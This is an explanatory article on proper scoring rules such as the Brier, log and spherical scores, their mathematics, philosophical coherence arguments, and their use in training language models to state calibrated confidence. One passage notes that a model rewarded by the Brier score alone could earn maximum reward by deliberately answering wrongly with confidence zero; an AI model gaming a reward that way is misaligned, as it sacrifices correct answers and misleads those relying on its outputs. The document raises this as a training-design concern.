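# Proper scoring rules and the Brier score as training targets for confidence, and when mixed targets keep the honest probability optimal

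## What a confidence number claims and how it is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in 1950 for checking rain forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry, so a lower score is better. Since 2025, researchers have often also used the formula to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write a probability next to each answer. The training procedure uses the Brier score to measure how good that probability was.

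Without such training, confidence numbers are poor. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from each of three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got only about 59% right on the study's maths benchmarks.

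### What would make "70% sure" right

Suppose a model answers a maths question and adds that it is 70% sure. Let c be the stated confidence, here 0.7, and let z be the outcome, with z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one. A single outcome can't settle whether c was a good number, because a claim of 70% allows for either result.

Checking whether a model's confidence numbers are accurate takes many answers. If a model gives a hundred answers with confidence 0.7 and about 70 are correct, it is calibrated at that value. In general, calibration means that among answers with confidence c, a share c are correct.

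Calibration is a weaker requirement than it sounds. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and writes 0.6 on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. The model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher numbers than wrong ones. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it writes 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong, its numbers are far too high. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

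Calibration is a property of a set of answers, but training needs a measure that applies to one answer at a time. Ideally, that measure would compare the stated confidence c with p, the true probability that the answer is right. We can observe only the outcome z, not p, and scoring rules are a way around this problem.

### A score that forecasters cannot play

Weather services had argued for half a century about how to score forecasts when Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Under most scoring schemes, a forecaster could do well by "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they thought.

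Brier's formula squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome for each class, adds the squares, and averages the sums over all occasions. With only two classes, rain and no rain, this counts the same gap twice. A 0.7 forecast of rain on a rainy day scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, and the worst possible score is 2. Work on language models uses the binary form, (c − z)², which gives 0.09 for the same forecast and never exceeds 1. Comparing the two requires halving the scores from Brier's original formula.

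In Brier's illustration, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who wrote 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, so telling the occasions apart improved the score considerably. A section of the Weather Bureau then tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. There was some grumbling, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to the forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

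Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They credit John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general property behind it. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents that property as a game against Nature: the player quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player pays a penalty that depends on both. Before the outcome is in, all the player can work out is the expected score, which is the penalty for each outcome weighted by how likely that outcome is:

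expected score = p × (score if z = 1) + (1 − p) × (score if z = 0)

With p = 0.7 and a stated confidence of 0.9, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if no other number has a lower expected score than c = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other number does worse. (Some authors flip the sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have the forecaster maximise the score, and nothing of substance changes.)

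A comparison of three rules makes the definitions concrete. The table gives expected scores when the true probability is 0.7 (own arithmetic).

| Stated confidence c | Brier score, (c − z)² | Plain gap between c and z | 0 if c is on the right side of 0.5, otherwise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
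| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier column is lowest at the honest 0.7, and a short proof shows that the same holds for every p. The plain gap is simpler than the Brier score but improper, because the best policy under it is to claim certainty. The last column amounts to scoring by accuracy. Honest and exaggerated reports score the same there, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, says that accuracy is not a proper rule at all. That is too strong under the standard definition, but accuracy still cannot train a model to write 0.7 when 0.99 earns the same score.

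### Probability given what?

The true probability p that an answer is right always depends on the information available. If a model solves a maths question in 6 of 10 attempts, the chance that its next attempt is right is about 0.6 before anyone reads it. Suppose a reader then finds a careful derivation with no obvious gap, and perhaps 90% of attempts that look like this one are right. The probability is now 0.9. Both values are correct, each given what the reader knew at the time.

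The 0.6 is the question-level probability, the chance that a fresh answer to this question is right. The 0.9 is the response-level probability, the chance that this particular answer is right given its text. Response-level probabilities must average to the question-level probability across the model's attempts. If half of the attempts look as good as the careful one, the other half must be right only 30% of the time on average (own arithmetic). In practice, people estimate the question-level probability with the success rate s, the share of n sampled answers that are correct, which is 6/10 here.

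The distinction is older than the current training methods. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, separated two quantities. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, and its ground truth is the fraction of sampled answers that are right. P(True) is the probability that one specific answer is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) built the same split into the output format. Its models write one confidence before they start reasoning and another after they have answered. Training compares the first with the success rate over a group of attempts and the second with the outcome of that one attempt.

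Treating the correctness of one answer as the model's success rate on a question leads to measurably worse predictions, because a single outcome is a very noisy estimate of that rate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions where a single sampled answer was wrong and found that the model's success rate on them ranged from 0 to 1. The team then predicted, for each question in a maths benchmark, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B would succeed. Predictions from the correctness of a single answer had a mean squared error of 0.154. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations, trained on question-level success, reduced the error to 0.013.

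Yang and colleagues argue that the ideal response-level confidence is always 0 or 1, since an answer is either correct or not. That is true for a reader who can work out everything that follows from the text, but such a reader would not need a confidence number. Wang and colleagues condition on the model's internal representation of the question, the reasoning and the answer, which contains less information than the full text. Many different answers, some right and some wrong, may look alike in that representation, and a confidence of 0.9 is correct if nine in ten of them are right. This reading seems more useful, and it is the one under which a response-level probability strictly between 0 and 1 makes sense.

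Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that covers all these cases. A rule is strictly proper exactly when, for any information a forecaster may have, only the probability of the outcome given that information gets the best expected score. The choice between 0.6 and 0.9 therefore depends on the information the model has when it writes the number, not on which strictly proper rule scores it.

### From grading forecasts to training on the score

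Brier used the score for grading, which is still a common use. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks language models four-choice questions, has them give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and averages (c − z)² over the questions. A model that guesses at random and honestly reports 25% gets 0.1875. Refusals are scored as such guesses, so a model can't look better calibrated by declining the hard questions. The benchmark treats a lower score as better calibration, which is a little loose because, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and the average alone does not show which of them is responsible for a poor score.

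Grading does not change the model, whereas training adjusts its parameters to lower the same score, used as a loss, or to raise its negative, used as a reward. For a human forecaster, an honest probability is the one she believes, and a proper rule gives her the best expected score for reporting it. Training does not need the model to hold any belief. It moves c towards the value that minimises the average score, and under a strictly proper rule that value is the rate at which answers turn out right, given the information available to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* concludes that no separate calibration step is necessary. This is a fair description of the optimum, but training may stop well short of it. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 34 to 14 percentage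 points on maths benchmarks and from 47 to 31 on general ones, which is a large improvement but still leaves confidence far from accuracy.

Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot change the weather, a language model writes both the answer and the confidence. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Finlay and colleagues keep a separate reward for correct answers partly for this reason.

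Two training methods recur throughout this work. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers show the model finished texts and adjust its parameters to make it more likely to write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, a program gives each one a reward, and trainers adjust the parameters to make texts with high rewards more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target number t to put in the text, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever number the model produces. Wang and colleagues use both. Their reinforcement learning includes the reward z − (c − z)², under which a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.91 on a right answer and −0.49 on a wrong one. For the supervised stage before it, they set the target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own outcome. On the question with 6 correct attempts out of 10, each right answer would get the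 target 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3 (own arithmetic). Neither target is the question-level probability, and it is far from obvious that either is the response-level one, so whether a model trained towards them ends up honest needs further analysis.

Anyone who trains a confidence number faces that problem at several points. They have to decide which of the two probabilities the number should express, and choose a scoring rule, or a combination of rules, whose optimum is at that probability. They have to build t from single outcomes, success rates, or a blend of the two with weight λ on the success rate, and deal with errors from a faulty answer key or a small sample. If the model is also to keep getting answers right, they have to give the scoring term a weight w against the reward for correctness. Finally, they train the model by one method or both and check on fresh questions that its confidence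 numbers match how often it is right.

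## Why the Brier score is minimised by the honest probability

If an answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score of a stated confidence c is

p(c − 1)² + (1 − p)c²

Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms turns this into

c² − 2pc + p

Adding p² and taking it away again completes the square:

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. It does not contain c, so no choice of confidence can change it. It is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. The term (c − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when c = p and positive for every other c, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

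With p = 0.7 the two parts look like this (own arithmetic).

| Stated confidence c | Irreducible part | Cost of misreporting | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The expected penalty added by exaggerating a probability grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration adds very little. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes 0.6 and announces 0.65. Her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to only 0.2425. In training, the correction to a stated confidence therefore weakens as that confidence approaches the honest probability.

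The same kind of calculation shows why absolute error, the gap between c and z, rewards claims of certainty. Its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which for p = 0.7 simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4c and is lowest at c = 1. Under this score, the forecaster who believes 0.6 but announces 0.65 lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a payment scheme with the same flaw, which pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain and reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it rises to 0.70. With only two outcomes, this payment is one minus the absolute error, so maximising it is the same as minimising the absolute error.

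Among powers of the gap, only the square has its minimum at the honest probability for every p. A cubed penalty also grows faster than the gap, but its best report for p = 0.7 is about 0.60 (own arithmetic), so it rewards underconfidence.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

There is a general recipe that covers the Brier score and every other proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to McCarthy's 1956 work and to the mathematician Leonard Savage in 1971. It starts from a convex curve φ over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards, so that each of its tangents lies on or below it. When the forecaster states c, draw the tangent to the curve at c. When the outcome z arrives, the loss is the vertical gap between the curve and that tangent at z:

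loss = φ(z) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(z − c)

Here φ′(c) is the slope of the curve at c. For the Brier score the curve is φ(x) = x², whose slope at c is 2c. The loss is then z² − c² − 2c(z − c), which simplifies to (c − z)².

The log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, comes from the curve φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x). This curve is zero at both ends and sags in the middle, and its slope at c is ln c − ln(1 − c). For a right answer the formula gives

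0 − c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) − (1 − c)(ln c − ln(1 − c))

The terms in ln(1 − c) cancel and −ln c remains. For a wrong answer the same steps leave −ln(1 − c).

Honesty is optimal for any such curve, which we can show by comparing heights at the point p. A tangent is a straight line, so averaging its heights at the two ends of the interval, with weight p on the right end and 1 − p on the left, gives its height at p. The same average of the curve's end heights gives the height at p of the chord, the straight line that joins the ends of the curve. The expected loss is therefore the vertical distance at p from the chord down to the tangent.

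The curve lies between the chord and the tangent and splits the distance between them into two pieces. The piece from the chord down to the curve depends only on p, so it is irreducible. The piece from the curve down to the tangent is the penalty for misreporting. If the curve has no straight stretches, this penalty is zero only when the tangent touches the curve at p, which means c = p. For the Brier score with p = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the chord is at 0.70, the curve at 0.49 and the tangent at 0.45. The pieces are 0.21 and 0.04, as in the table (own arithmetic).

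Mathematicians call the gap between curve and tangent a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is the squared distance (c − p)². For the log score it is

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two penalties for misreporting can differ a lot. If p = 0.7, claims of 0.5 and 0.9 both have a penalty of 0.04 under the Brier score, but under the log score their penalties are 0.08 and 0.15 (own arithmetic). A claim of 1.0 has a penalty of 0.09 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score, because there is a 30% chance of an outcome that the forecaster declared impossible.

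The recipe also works in reverse, so it covers every proper rule. Under any proper rule, the expected loss for a fixed report c is a straight line in p, and each possible report gives one such line. The best expected loss available at p is given by the lowest line there, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines is always concave. Because the rule is proper, no line is lower at p = c than the one for report c, so that line touches the edge at that point. Turned upside down, the edge is a convex curve and the lines are its tangents. The rule can differ from the one the recipe builds from this curve only by an added amount that depends on the outcome alone, which the forecaster can't influence.

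A convex curve with a straight stretch gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, since all reports along that stretch share a tangent. In *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Waggoner (2021) proved that a rule is strictly proper exactly when its curve is strictly convex, even if scores can be infinite, as with the log score. He suspected that experts already knew this, but he had found no earlier formal proof.

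The outcome can also be a quantity other than 0 or 1. In Neyman's example, a forecaster has to state how much rain will fall. Under any loss built from a strictly convex curve, her best report is the mean of her distribution over the possible amounts. For squared error, the expected loss splits as before, with the variance of the amount replacing p(1 − p). This matters for training targets that are fractions.

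### An average over yes/no decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper rules can also be built from decisions. Suppose a reader uses an answer when its confidence is above a threshold θ and discards it when the confidence is below. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which the penalty is 2θ for using a wrong answer and 2(1 − θ) for discarding a right one. A cautious reader has a high θ, because a wrong answer harms her much more than a missed right one.

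When θ = 0.8, using a wrong answer gives a loss of 1.6 and discarding a right one gives a loss of 0.4. If the answer is right with probability 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 from using it and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 from discarding it. The reader should therefore discard it, and an honest claim of 0.7 leads her to do so. A claim of 0.9 would lead her to use it, raising the expected loss by 0.20. A claim of 0.75 would still lead her to discard it, because it is below 0.8 (own arithmetic). Since 0.75 does as well as the honest 0.7, the loss at one threshold is proper but not strictly proper.

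Harmless misreports disappear once we average over all thresholds. Give every θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. A right answer with confidence c causes a loss of 2(1 − θ) at each threshold above c, and these losses add up to (1 − c)². A wrong answer causes a loss of 2θ at each threshold below c, and these add up to c². The result is exactly the Brier score. The log score comes from weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1. (Averaging over thresholds also yields a reward for training language models, which belongs with the other rewards.)

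This gives the penalty for misreporting a practical meaning. An exaggerated confidence c changes the reader's decision only if her threshold θ lies between the honest probability p and c. At such a threshold the extra expected loss is 2(θ − p), and integrating this from 0.7 to 0.9 gives the 0.04 in the table. Schervish's weights are another form of the McCarthy–Savage curve, because the weight at each threshold is proportional to how sharply the curve bends there. The Brier score's curve, x², bends equally everywhere, so all thresholds get equal weight. Accuracy is not strictly proper because it puts all the weight at θ = 0.5.

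Dimitriadis and colleagues use the representation to compare forecasters. They plot each forecaster's average loss at each threshold, and the area under the plot is the average Brier score. If one forecaster's plot is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper rule. If the plots cross, two proper rules can rank the forecasters differently, even though the ideal report is the same under all strictly proper rules. In a set of solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse log score (infinite against 0.587).

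### Credences that lose whatever happens

So far we have assumed that the forecaster has a probability p, which she can report or misreport. Propriety is defined by her expected score under p, so it doesn't explain why her numbers should obey the laws of probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found an argument that they should, without assuming any such p.

A person's credence in a statement is her degree of confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. These add up to 1.2, but the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. If A is true, her total Brier penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so she can know without any information about A that they do better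 than her own. The standard term for this is that 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6.

A pair of credences, one in A and one in not-A, can be plotted as a point in the plane. The truth is the point (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the credences that obey the probability laws form the line segment between these points. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the credences to the truth. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and moving it to the nearest point on the segment, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends, so the penalty falls whether or not A is true.

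Credences that satisfy the probability laws are called coherent. Predd and colleagues give an example in which the incoherence is less obvious. Let E and F be events such that E can't happen without F, for instance rain before noon and rain at some time in the day. One forecaster gives E 0.6 and F 0.9. Her rival gives E 0.95 and F 0.55, which is incoherent because E is never likelier than F. There are three possible results:

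| What happens | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| F only | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.205 |

For any incoherent forecast, there is a coherent forecast with a lower total penalty however the events turn out, and no such alternative exists for a forecast that is already coherent. De Finetti proved this for the quadratic penalty. Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous, strictly proper rule when the penalties for separate events are added up.

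Their proof uses the same geometric argument, with the rule's own Bregman divergence in place of squared distance. Coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible truths, which form a convex set. By a property of Bregman divergences, replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest point of that set reduces the divergence from every possible truth by at least the divergence between the new forecast and the old one. In the example with A and not-A, the squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.02, which is exactly the drop from 0.52 to 0.50.

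No rival can do at least as well as a coherent forecast in every case, because the coherent forecast agrees with some assignment of probabilities. A rival that did so would also do at least as well on average under those probabilities, and strict propriety rules that out. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extended the theorem to scoring rules that are not sums over separate events.

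### Accuracy as a reason to obey the probability laws

Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that credences that break the probability laws are irrational. In an older argument for this conclusion, someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if A is false, pays $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar. A critic can answer that this shows only that she is a bad gambler. James Joyce in 1998, and later Richard Pettigrew, wanted an argument about the quality of the beliefs themselves.

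The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) lays out the argument in its current form. One premise is that a continuous, strictly proper rule measures how good credences are. Joyce and Pettigrew take this goodness to be accuracy, the closeness of credences to the truth. The other premise is that nobody should hold credences if some alternative is better in every possible world and nothing dominates that alternative. With the theorem, these premises imply that rational credences are coherent.

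The argument depends on the scoring rule being proper, and it fails at the first step under absolute error. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a total loss of 1.0 whether or not A is true. For any pair of credences in A and not-A, the loss if A is true and the loss if A is false add up to 2, so no pair can do better in both cases (own arithmetic). Joyce's later defence of strict propriety is that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. If another set had an equally good expected score, calculated from the person's own credences, a person with that evidence would be permitted to switch. Alan Hájek criticised this defence and Pettigrew has answered him. The defence seems persuasive where the evidence is a known chance, since someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time should not be drawn towards certainty. But it protects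 only coherent credences from such switching, and someone who doubts that credences should be coherent may fairly ask why.

Even if we accept the Brier score as the measure of accuracy, dominance can conflict with evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe a coin known to have a 0.7 chance of heads. Someone has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Her credence in heads fits what she knows, but every pair of credences that dominates hers has a different value for heads. The nearest coherent pair, for example, is 0.55 and 0.45. To adopt any dominating pair, she would have to give up a credence that matches her evidence, and it is unclear why she should.

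A natural reply is that a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence about tails, so credences of 0.7 and 0.6 did not fit the evidence to begin with. Pettigrew makes this precise with a version of the argument that compares credences by their expected score under the known chances instead of their score in each possible world. The expected score is 0.51 for the original pair, 0.465 for the nearest coherent pair, and 0.42 for the pair 0.7 and 0.3 (own arithmetic). The best choice is therefore to keep 0.7 for heads and change the credence in tails to 0.3.

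Aaron Bronfman pointed out that the recommended replacement for the same incoherent credences may depend on which proper rule is used. A replacement that is safe under one rule may risk a heavy loss under another, so perhaps a person who accepts several rules is allowed to keep her incoherent credences. This is a problem for a theory that doesn't specify the measure of accuracy, but it doesn't arise once someone has fixed a single rule, as anyone who trains a model must.

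Three further objections have close counterparts in training.

- **Credences that change the facts.** Imagine a mind-reader who controls whether X is true. He makes it true if your credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X. If they are anything else, he makes X false when your credence in X is above 0.5 and true when it is not. The incoherent pair then costs 0.05, while any coherent pair costs at least 0.50 (own arithmetic). Joyce and Pettigrew reply by limiting the dominance principle to cases where the credences do not influence the facts. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that beliefs are not actions and need a different principle, and Michael Caie takes the case as a reason to give up the argument. For training, the restriction seems the right lesson, because a language model that writes its own answers does influence the outcome.
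- **Scores whose weight depends on the outcome.** Levinstein argues that some beliefs matter more if they are true. Someone's wellbeing matters more to you in a world where you have met and love them. But if the weight on a score depends on the outcome, the rule stops being strictly proper. Suppose the Brier score counts double for right answers. For p = 0.7 the best report is then about 0.82 (own arithmetic). Anyone who reweights right and wrong answers during training changes what counts as the optimal confidence.
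- **Having fewer opinions.** Credences of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A cost 0.50, but someone with an opinion only about A pays 0.25. Taking the average penalty instead of the total does not solve the problem, because the best policy would then be to hold a single credence of 1 in something trivially true. Jennifer Carr started the study of such comparisons, and Pettigrew has proved that no measure meets every reasonable requirement on them. The dominance theorem avoids the issue by comparing credences about the same statements. The charge for refusals in ConfidenceBench serves the same purpose.

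These objections are to the further claim that accuracy alone requires a person to have coherent credences, not to the proof that c = p minimises the expected Brier score. The claim looks sound when the credences can't affect the facts and a single strictly proper rule has already been chosen.

### Honest numbers can be badly informed

Coherence is also a weak requirement. Whatever the evidence about A, credences of 0.99 in A and 0.01 in not-A are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. Propriety likewise makes it optimal to report one's own probability, but does not make that probability any better.

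Suppose a forecaster believes that each answer in a set has a 0.9 chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. She honestly reports 0.9 and expects an average Brier score of 0.09. Her actual average is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 (own arithmetic). Given her belief, no other report would have had a better expected score. The second term in the sum, (c − p)², is the penalty for her mistaken belief, and it would be the same if she had known the true rate and lied by reporting 0.9.

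An honest, calibrated forecaster can still lack information that would improve her score. In the earlier example, a model gets a question right 60% of the time because the careful half of its attempts are right 90% of the time and the shaky half 30%. A forecaster who sees only the question should say 0.6 each time, and her expected score is 0.24. A forecaster who reads the attempts should say 0.9 or 0.3, and her expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15 (own arithmetic). Both are honest and calibrated. Their expected scores differ by 0.09, which is the squared distance between 0.6 and the better-informed probability, 0.3² in either case. Neyman concludes more generally that the divergence between an old probability and an updated one is the expected value of the new information, measured in score.

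Training lowers the average score over actual outcomes, so it moves the mistaken 0.9 down towards 0.6, the fraction of answers that are correct. If nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes careful attempts from shaky ones, its optimal confidence is 0.6 for all of them, and the lowest average score it can reach is 0.24. A model that learns to distinguish them can reach 0.15. The Brier score rewards that improvement but doesn't identify the signs of a shaky attempt, so the model has to learn them.

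## Choosing a scoring rule and combining several

All strictly proper rules have the same optimum, the honest probability, so strict propriety gives no reason to choose one over another. They differ in how heavily they penalize reports that miss the optimum. This matters in training because a model that is still learning misses it on almost every answer.

Besides the Brier score and the log score, statisticians often discuss the spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to work in psychology from 1964. It treats c and 1 − c as the coordinates of an arrow and rescales the arrow to length 1, which puts its tip on a circle. The reward is the rescaled coordinate for the actual outcome, which is c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a right answer and (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a wrong one. Subtracting the reward from 1 gives a loss. The table compares the three losses for a wrong answer (own arithmetic).

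| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical losses never exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.02 to the Brier loss and 2.3 to the log loss.

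A rule's weights on readers' thresholds show which decisions it favours. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, and the spherical score gives 0.5 almost three times the weight of thresholds near 0 or 1 (own arithmetic). The log score therefore suits a reader who acts only on near-certainty, such as someone who lets a program delete files without review, and the spherical score suits a reader who uses any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If nobody knows the readers' thresholds, the Brier score's equal weights are a sensible default.

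### Same optimum, different rankings

Suppose every answer in a set has a 0.9 chance of being right. Model A reports 0.99 confidence for every answer, and model B reports 0.75. Neither reports the honest probability, and the scoring rules rank the two models differently (own arithmetic).

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.094 |
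| Model A, 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.099 |
| Model B, 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.115 |

Model A has the better Brier and spherical scores, and model B has the better log score. With model A, readers whose thresholds are between 0.9 and 0.99 use answers they should discard. With model B, readers whose thresholds are between 0.75 and 0.9 discard answers they should use. B's range is wider, so B does worse under equal weights, but the log score puts most of its weight on A's range.

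Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so they recommend choosing the rule to fit the application.

The same disagreement can affect what a model learns. If a model in practice writes only 0.75 or 0.99, training on the Brier score moves it towards 0.99 for these answers, while training on the log score moves it towards 0.75.

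### How strongly each rule corrects an error

Many systems compute the confidence from an unrestricted number u, called a logit, with the sigmoid function c = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Training changes u in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the slope measures how strongly one answer affects the confidence.

For any rule built from a convex curve φ, the slope of the loss with respect to c is φ″(c)(c − z), where φ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The sigmoid contributes a further factor of c(1 − c). For the log score φ″(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), which cancels that factor and leaves

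c − z

For the Brier score φ″ is 2 everywhere, so nothing cancels and the slope is

2(c − z)c(1 − c)

A wrong answer produces these slopes (own arithmetic):

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Under the Brier score, the push against a wrong answer is strongest at a confidence of two thirds and then shrinks, even though the loss keeps growing, so the most confident wrong answers get little correction. If answers at confidence 0.99 are right only 60% of the time, the average slope is 0.39 for the log score and 0.008 for the Brier score. Both scores have their optimum at 0.6, but a model trained on the Brier score may take a very long time to get there.

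Common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, which partly compensates when all slopes are small, but they don't change how much one answer counts relative to another in the same batch. Suppose a batch contains a wrong answer with confidence 0.99 and a right answer with confidence 0.6. Under the log score, the slopes have sizes 0.99 and 0.40, so the confident error has about two and a half times as much influence as the right answer. Under the Brier score, the sizes are 0.02 and 0.19, so the confident error has about a tenth as much influence as the right answer.

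Whether that is good depends on the error. If the model really was wrong, the log score gives the correction it needs. If the answer key was wrong, the log score lets a single bad label dominate the batch, and the weak response of the Brier score is an advantage. (When the score serves as a reward for a written number, its size directly affects the update, so the missing upper limit of the log score matters even more.)

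### Arguments for a favourite

Several writers have argued that one proper rule is the right one on principle. The economist and Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten did so for the quadratic rule, the general form of the Brier score, in 1998. He showed that, apart from changes of scale and starting point, it is the only rule that meets four requirements:

- Relabelling the possible outcomes does not change the score.
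- Adding an outcome that has probability zero and does not happen does not change the score.
- The honest report has the best expected score, and no other report equals it.
- If one of two forecasts is true and the other false, the expected penalty for the false one is the same whichever of them is true.

Selten called the last requirement neutrality, and it is the one that excludes the log score. Suppose the true probability of an event is either 1% or 10%, and a forecaster reports the other value. The Brier penalty for misreporting is 0.0081 in both cases. The log penalty is 0.14 for reporting 1% when the truth is 10%, but only 0.07 for reporting 10% when the truth is 1% (own arithmetic).

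A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review supports the link between neutrality and the quadratic rule. Under mild conditions, the penalty for misreporting is symmetric only for a family of rules called kernel scores. For yes/no outcomes, these are all multiples of the Brier score, apart from terms the forecaster can't influence.

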